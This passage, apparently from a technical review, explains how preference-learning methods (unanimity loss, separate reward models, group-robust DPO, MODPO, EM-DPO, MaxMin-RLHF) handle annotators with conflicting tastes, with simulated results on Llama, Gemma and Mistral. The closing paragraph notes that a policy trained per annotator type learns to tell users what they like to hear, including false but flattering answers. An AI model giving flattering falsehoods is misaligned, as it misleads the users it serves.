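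If group A's lead rises by one point and group B's falls by one, the average lead stays the same, and so does the best policy, but the ratio for the pattern in which only A chose short becomes e times as large. A consistent loss must give the same policy after this change and any other that keeps the average fixed. Any effects of the mixed patterns on the policy would have to cancel out in all these cases. Exponentials of different leads can't cancel for every combination of leads, so each mixed pattern must have no effect on the policy.

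Shirali and colleagues state the theorem for more than three types, but this argument requires only two, so the result holds in both running examples. There are several consistent losses, which differ only in how they use the unanimous cases.

Mixed votes still contain information about what each group wants. But a single policy represents only one reward difference for each pair of responses, so it cannot represent each group's difference separately. Developers can use mixed votes in a loss if they give up exact consistency, as the variance correction does, or train additional models.

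### Averaging separate reward models

Shirali and colleagues recommend a more practical alternative, which is to train a reward model for each type using only that type's labels. The developer averages the models' scores, weighted by each type's share of the population, and uses the averages to relabel a set of comparisons for DPO to train on. The method uses every label and avoids reinforcement learning, and it approaches the best policy for the average reward if the reward models are accurate. Each type's scores have an arbitrary zero point, but shifting them adds the same constant to every response's average, so the differences between responses stay the same.

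What DPO learns depends on how the developer writes the new labels. In the summary example, the averaged scores put short 1/3 of a point above medium. If the developer draws labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, short wins 58.3% of the time. The labels then come from a single set of scores, so DPO recovers those scores whichever pairs are most common. If the developer instead always marks the response with the higher average as the winner, short wins 100% of its comparisons with medium. DPO then gets the order right but pushes medium's probability towards zero, as it does to the loser of any unanimous pair.

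Separate models also let a developer change the rule for combining people's preferences. Shirali and colleagues mention that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight, which they regard as a social question rather than a technical one. With one score per type, the developer can apply that weight before relabelling, without collecting new comparisons.

The method needs a separate model for each type, and strong preferences are hard to measure even within a type. Group B, which scores y2 six points above y1, chooses y1 about once in 400 comparisons. With 200 labels on that pair, there is a 61% chance that group B never chooses y1, in which case we cannot tell from those labels whether the lead is 6 points or 60. Comparisons with responses of intermediate quality help, because the model can add up the smaller leads.

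The types must also be known. Shirali and colleagues suggest identifying them with questionnaires, but these add to the work of annotation and must ask about the right things. Party affiliation, which they use in their analysis of the Pew surveys, may not predict who wants a long summary. Inferring the types from choices requires richer data than single comparisons. For example, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) calls for rankings of three responses.

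### A test on a language model

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity loss on the language model Llama-3-8B. They took prompts and response pairs from HH-RLHF, discarded the original labels and simulated three types of annotator, who scored each response by the combined length of prompt and response. One type preferred long texts, one short texts and one medium-length texts. The true average reward was therefore known for every response. The training set had 160,800 pairs and the test set 17,104.

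For the standard methods, a randomly chosen type labelled each pair. For the unanimity loss, the researchers sampled votes from all three types until the votes agreed, then used that choice as the label. They applied both approaches to an explicit reward model and to a policy trained directly, and measured how often each ranked a test pair in the same order as the average reward.

| Agreement with the average reward | Pooled labels | Unanimous labels | Gain in each of five runs |
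|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 points |
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 points |

The unanimity loss did better in all five runs, and the average gain was about the same for both kinds of model. This supports the theory, but the two methods didn't use the same number of labels. The test sampled votes on each pair until the types agreed, so every pair got a usable label, whereas a real developer would have to discard the pairs that caused disagreement. On a pair like short against medium, agreement takes about 11 rounds of three votes, or 32 labels, while the standard method uses one. The test therefore shows how much the right loss can help when labels are unlimited, but not whether a developer with a fixed labelling budget would do better with unanimity than with DPO.

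The gap between the reward model and the policy is much larger, at 22 points. Disagreement between annotator types can't explain it, since both methods trained on the same labels and have the same ideal solution. The gap is also just as wide with the unanimity loss. It fits earlier findings that implicit rewards tend to rank responses less well than explicit ones, although those studies found smaller gaps on familiar data.

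The setup may have made the task harder for the policy. The researchers used a uniform reference policy, and if that gives every response the same probability, the implicit reward is beta times the log probability of the text plus a constant. Each additional token lowers the log probability, so the policy had to overcome a built-in bias towards short texts to rank them by a reward that depended on length, whereas a reward model only has to learn to measure length. The gap might be smaller for other tastes.

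Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure what the policy writes. A policy could rank two existing responses in the wrong order and still write texts of a length that suits the average annotator, or rank them correctly and write texts of a length that doesn't. The researchers didn't report the average reward of the text their Llama models generated, so we can't conclude from the 22-point gap that RLHF would have served these three types better than direct training.

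The simulated types are simpler than people in ways that favour the new loss. They are equally common, follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and care about only one measurable quality. Length is a realistic source of conflict, since it often came up in the disputed pairs from public datasets. But a real annotator who likes short answers will often choose a more accurate long one, and no list of types would capture every such trade-off. The experiment also left out the variance correction and the relabelling method, so the paper does not test the approach that Shirali and colleagues consider most practical. They cite another team's work as evidence that relabelling followed by DPO is effective.

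## Training several policies instead of one

Averaging separate reward models, as Shirali and colleagues recommend, still gives everybody the same policy. A developer could instead train a separate policy for each type of annotator. In the summary-length example, with beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best single policy for the average reward is worth about 1.74 points to groups A and B and 0.26 to group C. If DPO trained one policy per group on that group's comparisons alone, A and B would each get about 3.79 points from their own policy, and C would get about 0.58. This would also remove DPO's usual bias, because a single set of scores produced all the labels that each policy learns from.

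### Known groups and known qualities

The simplest case is a dataset that records each annotator's group, such as their country. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, write the group into the prompt, so that one network can respond differently to each group. They minimise the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss, rather than the average loss.

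Training alternates between two updates. After drawing a comparison, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that annotator's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a DPO step scaled by the group's weight. Groups with high accumulated losses therefore get more weight. Both updates correct for group size, and the same scheme works with IPO's squared loss.

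In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, this method gave the worse-off group a lower loss than ordinary DPO or IPO. It also did better than reweighting the data by group size, though the advantage was small when the groups differed only in size. To test the method on real opinions, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from five countries (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan) in the GlobalOpinionQA dataset. They treated each country's most common answer as the preferred response. Over five runs, the group-robust version of IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-performing country.

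The extra weight went to two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training. The gain may therefore be due more to gaps in what the base model had learned than to conflict between countries. Ramesh and colleagues also report little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

A high loss doesn't always mean that a group is badly served. In the summary-length example, group C has mild preferences and chooses inconsistently, so its average loss over the three pairs can't fall below about 0.62, while group A's can fall to 0.29. Without preference training, each group's loss would be 0.69. The worst-group loss reaches its minimum once the policy fits group C and group A's loss is below 0.62, so group A may end up hardly better off than with no training. Ramesh and colleagues describe a setting that would reduce this risk by trading worst-group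 loss against average loss.

The method also needs the group's name in the prompt. Without it, one policy would have to serve everyone. If two groups had opposite majorities on a pair, the worst-group loss would be lowest at an exact tie between the responses, because favouring either would raise one group's loss above its value at a tie. This holds regardless of the groups' sizes or the strength of their preferences.

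Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced, divides the problem by quality instead of by group. Suppose the target is a weighted sum, v · r₁ + (1 − v) · r₂, where r₁ scores helpfulness and r₂ scores harmlessness. If the developer already has a reward model for r₂, DPO's algebra gives a loss for the helpfulness comparisons:

−log σ([h − (1 − v) · (r₂(winner) − r₂(loser))] / v)

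Here h is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The term in r₂ removes the part of h that harmlessness explains, so only the rest has to match the helpfulness labels. Each value of v gives a different policy, so a developer can train one to match a particular user's priorities. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* describes the method as theoretically equivalent to multi-objective RLHF but more efficient. The experiments covered at most three objectives and did not include multi-turn dialogue or mathematical reasoning.

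MODPO suits people who agree about what is helpful and what is harmful but weigh the two differently. If they disagree about what counts as helpful, the helpfulness labels again pool conflicting preferences, and training on them produces the usual Borda compromise. Chidambaram and colleagues add that labels for each quality cost more than plain choices, and that developers must choose the qualities before collecting data, even though they can't anticipate many of the cultural and political factors that matter.

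### Finding the types from the choices

Chidambaram and colleagues assume no such list and no group labels. Their method, EM-DPO, needs only a record of which choices came from the same annotator. It uses expectation-maximisation, as did the method that Aouad and colleagues compared with the sign estimator, but it trains policies instead of reward models.

The developer chooses a number of types, K, and trains K policies in repeated rounds. Each round has two steps. The first estimates the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

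γ(i, k) ∝ w_k · P_k(i's first choice) · P_k(i's second choice) · …

where w_k is the current estimate of type k's share and P_k is the probability that policy k's implicit reward gives to a choice. The values for each annotator must sum to 1. The second step updates each w_k to the average of γ(i, k) over all annotators and retrains each policy by DPO, counting annotator i's comparisons with weight γ(i, k).

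Suppose three policies already match the three summary-length groups. An annotator picks short over medium, which group B does with probability 0.953 and groups A and C each do with probability 0.269. There is then a 64% chance that the annotator belongs to group B. If the same person next picks medium over long, which is common in groups B and C but rare in group A, the probabilities become 77% for B, 22% for C and 1% for A. In the next DPO run, these two comparisons are weighted mostly towards group B's policy.

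The K policies must start out different. If they began as identical copies, every annotator would belong equally to every type, so all the policies would get the same training and stay identical. Chidambaram and colleagues begin by clustering annotators with a simpler method, and they warn that the result is sensitive to this starting point.

### Why a third response helps

With only one choice from each annotator, the first step has little data, and win rates on pairs can also fail to reveal annotators' tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues show this with a population in which half the annotators have some taste vector and the other half have its exact opposite. Since σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, the two halves cancel on every pair, and every win rate is 50%. The win rates would be the same if the tastes were twice as strong or if the annotators had no tastes at all.

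The cancellation does not happen when annotators choose a favourite from three responses. Their choices distinguish the three summary-length groups from the population that slightly prefers medium summaries, even though both give identical pairwise labels.

| Share choosing each length as favourite | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups in conflict | 38.8% | 22.3% | 38.8% |
| One group in agreement | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.2% |

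Groups A and B have opposite preferences, but both avoid the medium length when all three are available. A few hundred of these choices would usually be enough to tell the two populations apart.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. A 2012 theorem by Fox and co-authors implies that one choice per person from at least three options is enough to determine the whole distribution of tastes, if the number of people is unlimited. The theorem assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that tastes don't depend on which responses a person sees, that the features vary freely around zero, and that very strong tastes are rare enough. Real responses can only approximate the free variation in features.

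The theorem removes only one obstacle to learning the average reward. Shirali and colleagues' argument about populations made up almost entirely of indifferent people also applies when people choose among three options. In such a population, each option's share would be very close to a third, so the number of labels needed could still be enormous.

Many varied pairs judged by the same person also reveal that person's tastes, but there must be at least as many pairs as features. With the 2,880 features that Aouad and colleagues used, each annotator would have to judge at least 2,880 pairs, each more than once, because the calculation uses choice probabilities rather than single choices.

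### How well EM-DPO works

Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether it helps to give annotators three options instead of two. They simulated annotators with three personalities, who chose between phrases from a personality questionnaire. The first two personalities were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of the population. Each annotator made one choice, from either two phrases or three. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and measured accuracy for each personality using the trained policy that suited it best.

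| Accuracy by personality | First (30%) | Second (30%) | Third (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

When EM-DPO is trained on pairs, its average accuracy, weighted by population share, is 58.0%, the same as a single policy's, as the theory predicts. Training on choices among three options raises the average to 60.4%, with the gains going to the two opposed personalities. This supports the theory, but the result is still far below the 74.4% possible when types are known. The researchers describe the three-way version as the most accurate, but the single policy beat it on the third personality.

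A second test used GlobalOpinionQA with four countries (Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan). Each of 1,500 simulated annotators answered 32 questions according to their country's recorded opinions, which gave EM-DPO much more information about each person. EM-DPO's accuracy ranged from 71.0% to 76.7% across the countries, compared with 68.1% to 75.4% for a single policy, but the single policy was more accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

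EM-DPO had clearly larger reward margins, the gaps between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers. Its margins even exceeded those of policies trained with the true country labels, and the researchers suggest that it found structure within countries. But a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. It can also mean that training moved the policy further from the reference policy, and EM-DPO trained for five rounds.

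### Merging the policies again

A developer who can't tell which type a user belongs to still needs a single policy. Chidambaram and colleagues merge the policies for each type by min-max regret. They score responses for each type with the implicit reward of that type's own policy. A type's regret is the average score of its own policy's responses minus the average score of the merged policy's, so the reward's unknown constants cancel. The merged policy minimises the largest regret, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

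Doing this exactly requires generating new text from the policy at every step, so the researchers use an approximation that takes less compute. It trains a single policy by DPO for a few batches, measures each type's regret, raises the weight of annotators who probably belong to the types with the most regret, and repeats. Another version trains no new policy and only finds the best proportions for mixing the existing ones.

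On the survey data, the largest regret was 1.73 for the merged policy, 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the separate policies at random. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These regrets are calculated for the types that EM-DPO inferred, so any error in the clustering affects them too.

### Whether protecting the worst-off group is a well-defined goal

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, had already argued that one reward can't serve a diverse population. They prove a lower bound on the gap between the reward fitted to pooled labels and a group's own reward. This bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. A second bound shows that the group gets less reward from the resulting policy than from one trained for it alone. In their film-review experiment, most annotators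 cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The model trained on pooled labels wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

The theorem measures a group's loss against the best policy for that group, and any shared policy can fall short of that when groups want opposite things. The proposed remedy is also a single policy and, like any other, has an implicit reward. It differs from ordinary RLHF in how it combines the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues fit a reward model to each group by expectation-maximisation, then maximise the average reward of the worst-off group, following the egalitarian principle in social choice theory.

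Shirali and colleagues argue that comparison data can't define the egalitarian goal. In the summary-length example without a penalty, the egalitarian policy always writes medium summaries, which give every group exactly 1 point. Adding 2 points to all of group C's scores changes nobody's choices, but group C is no longer the worst off, and the egalitarian policy becomes an even mix of short and long summaries.

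Their Proposition 3.1 generalises the example to any rule that combines the types' scores for a response into one number and ranks responses the same way whatever constants we add to each type's scores. The proof uses a stricter condition, that the gap between two combined scores depends only on the gaps in each type's scores. If the rule is also continuous, or never lowers a response's combined score when a type's score rises, it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes the egalitarian rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities. Cubing the average would rank responses in the same order as the average does, but the gaps between cubes change with the constants, and with a penalty those gaps determine the policy.

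The proposition depends on three assumptions. The first is that the rule uses only the types' scores for the response in question. Shirali and colleagues note that the result doesn't apply to the Borda count, which also uses scores for other responses. It doesn't apply to min-max regret for the same reason. Min-max regret compares each type's reward with what that type could have had, so the constants cancel. Comparison data can therefore define a rule that protects the worst-off.

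The second assumption is that every type's choices follow its scores equally closely. If b may differ between types, the average fails the same test. Suppose group B in the two-group example has a b of 2 and true scores half as large, at 1.5, 4.5 and 2. Its choices stay the same, but the average reward now favours y1 over y2. The argument against the egalitarian rule would then exclude the average too, so it can't show that the average is the only sound target.

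The third is that all the constants are equally good. Adding a constant to a type's reward doesn't change its gain over the reference policy, so a developer could fix the constants by counting only that gain. The table applies the different rules to the summary-length example, with no penalty and a uniform reference policy.

| Rule | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Any mix of short and long |
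| Highest reward for the worst-off group | Medium only |
| The same, with 2 points added to group C | Half short, half long |
| Highest gain over the reference for the worst-off group | A third of each, which is the reference policy |
| Lowest maximum regret | Half short, half long |

The last rule gives groups A and B a regret of 2 and group C a regret of 1, which is the most group C could have. Because regret is measured in points, a rule based on it can protect people with strong preferences at the expense of people with mild ones.

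Choosing between these policies is a decision about values, and the proposition allows any weights, including a large weight for a small minority. Shirali and colleagues consider equal weights natural because unequal ones need a strong justification, but this is a moral position that does not follow from the mathematics. In a game of this kind, the policy with the lowest maximum regret is also the best policy for some weighted average, here one with half the weight on A and half on B. Minimising the maximum regret therefore differs from choosing the weights directly mainly in that the weights come from the calculation.

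### A policy for every user

The number of types can grow until each user has their own. Shirali and colleagues describe a method by Li, Lipton and Leqi that turns information about a user into a numerical representation and trains it together with the language model, using a personalised form of DPO. Such methods avoid a separate model for each person, but they have to learn from the few choices each person makes.

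Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, examines when a learner can work out both the features users care about and how much each user values them. In Kang's model, all users share the same features, such as detail or humour, and each has personal weights for them. If every user gave detail twice as much weight as humour, their choices would reveal only that combination, and the learner couldn't separate the two features. Disagreement helps here because users with different priorities provide the missing information.

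Kang proves that the population's weights must cover every direction in feature space where an error could change which response is best for someone. If they do, the total loss of a simple learner that repeatedly fits the data and samples from the resulting policy stays bounded, however long it runs. Otherwise, the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with time. Weights that span the whole feature space meet this condition, but spanning it requires at least as many users as features.

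The theory assumes that the learner knows who made each choice. It also assumes that each user's best response leads the next by a fixed margin, which rules out the close calls common in real preference data. Kang tested the result only in simulations. With 10 users and 10 features, the learner's losses occurred early and then nearly stopped. Kang also cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones on both preference prediction and final quality.

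### What separate policies cost

Dividing annotators into types also divides the data. In EM-DPO's survey test, each annotator made 32 choices, far more than the average Chatbot Arena user. When each person makes only a few choices, adding groups can make the estimates worse, as it did for Aouad and colleagues.

Memory use grows in proportion to the number of types, and computation grows at least as fast. Chidambaram and colleagues used eight high-end GPUs, on which one DPO run took about 15 minutes. At that rate, four types over five rounds would take about five hours, and the merging step would take roughly six more. Sharing some parameters between the policies saves memory but lets training for one type affect the policies for the others.

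The right number of types is not known in advance, so the researchers chose it using a validation set of many choices from a few varied people. Accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of types changed. Although the personality data contained three types, they settled on four for both datasets because reward margins peaked there or rose only slightly beyond it.

Choosing a policy for a user also requires identifying their type. The system could ask the user to make a few comparisons and apply EM-DPO's first step, but in the summary-length example, two choices still left a 23% chance that the user was not in group B. A wrong guess can be worse than a compromise policy, since group B's policy would give a member of group A short summaries 94% of the time.

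Even a correct guess about a user's type can do harm, because a policy trained on one type's choices learns to say what that type likes to hear. In the survey data, 84% of Mexican respondents supported using the army against drug traffickers, so a policy for that type learns to answer in favour. Another country's policy may learn the opposite, and neither learns to set out the arguments. If some annotators reward false but flattering answers, their policy will learn to give them. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A possible compromise is to use MODPO, with the developer fixing the weight on safety for everyone and users setting the other weights.
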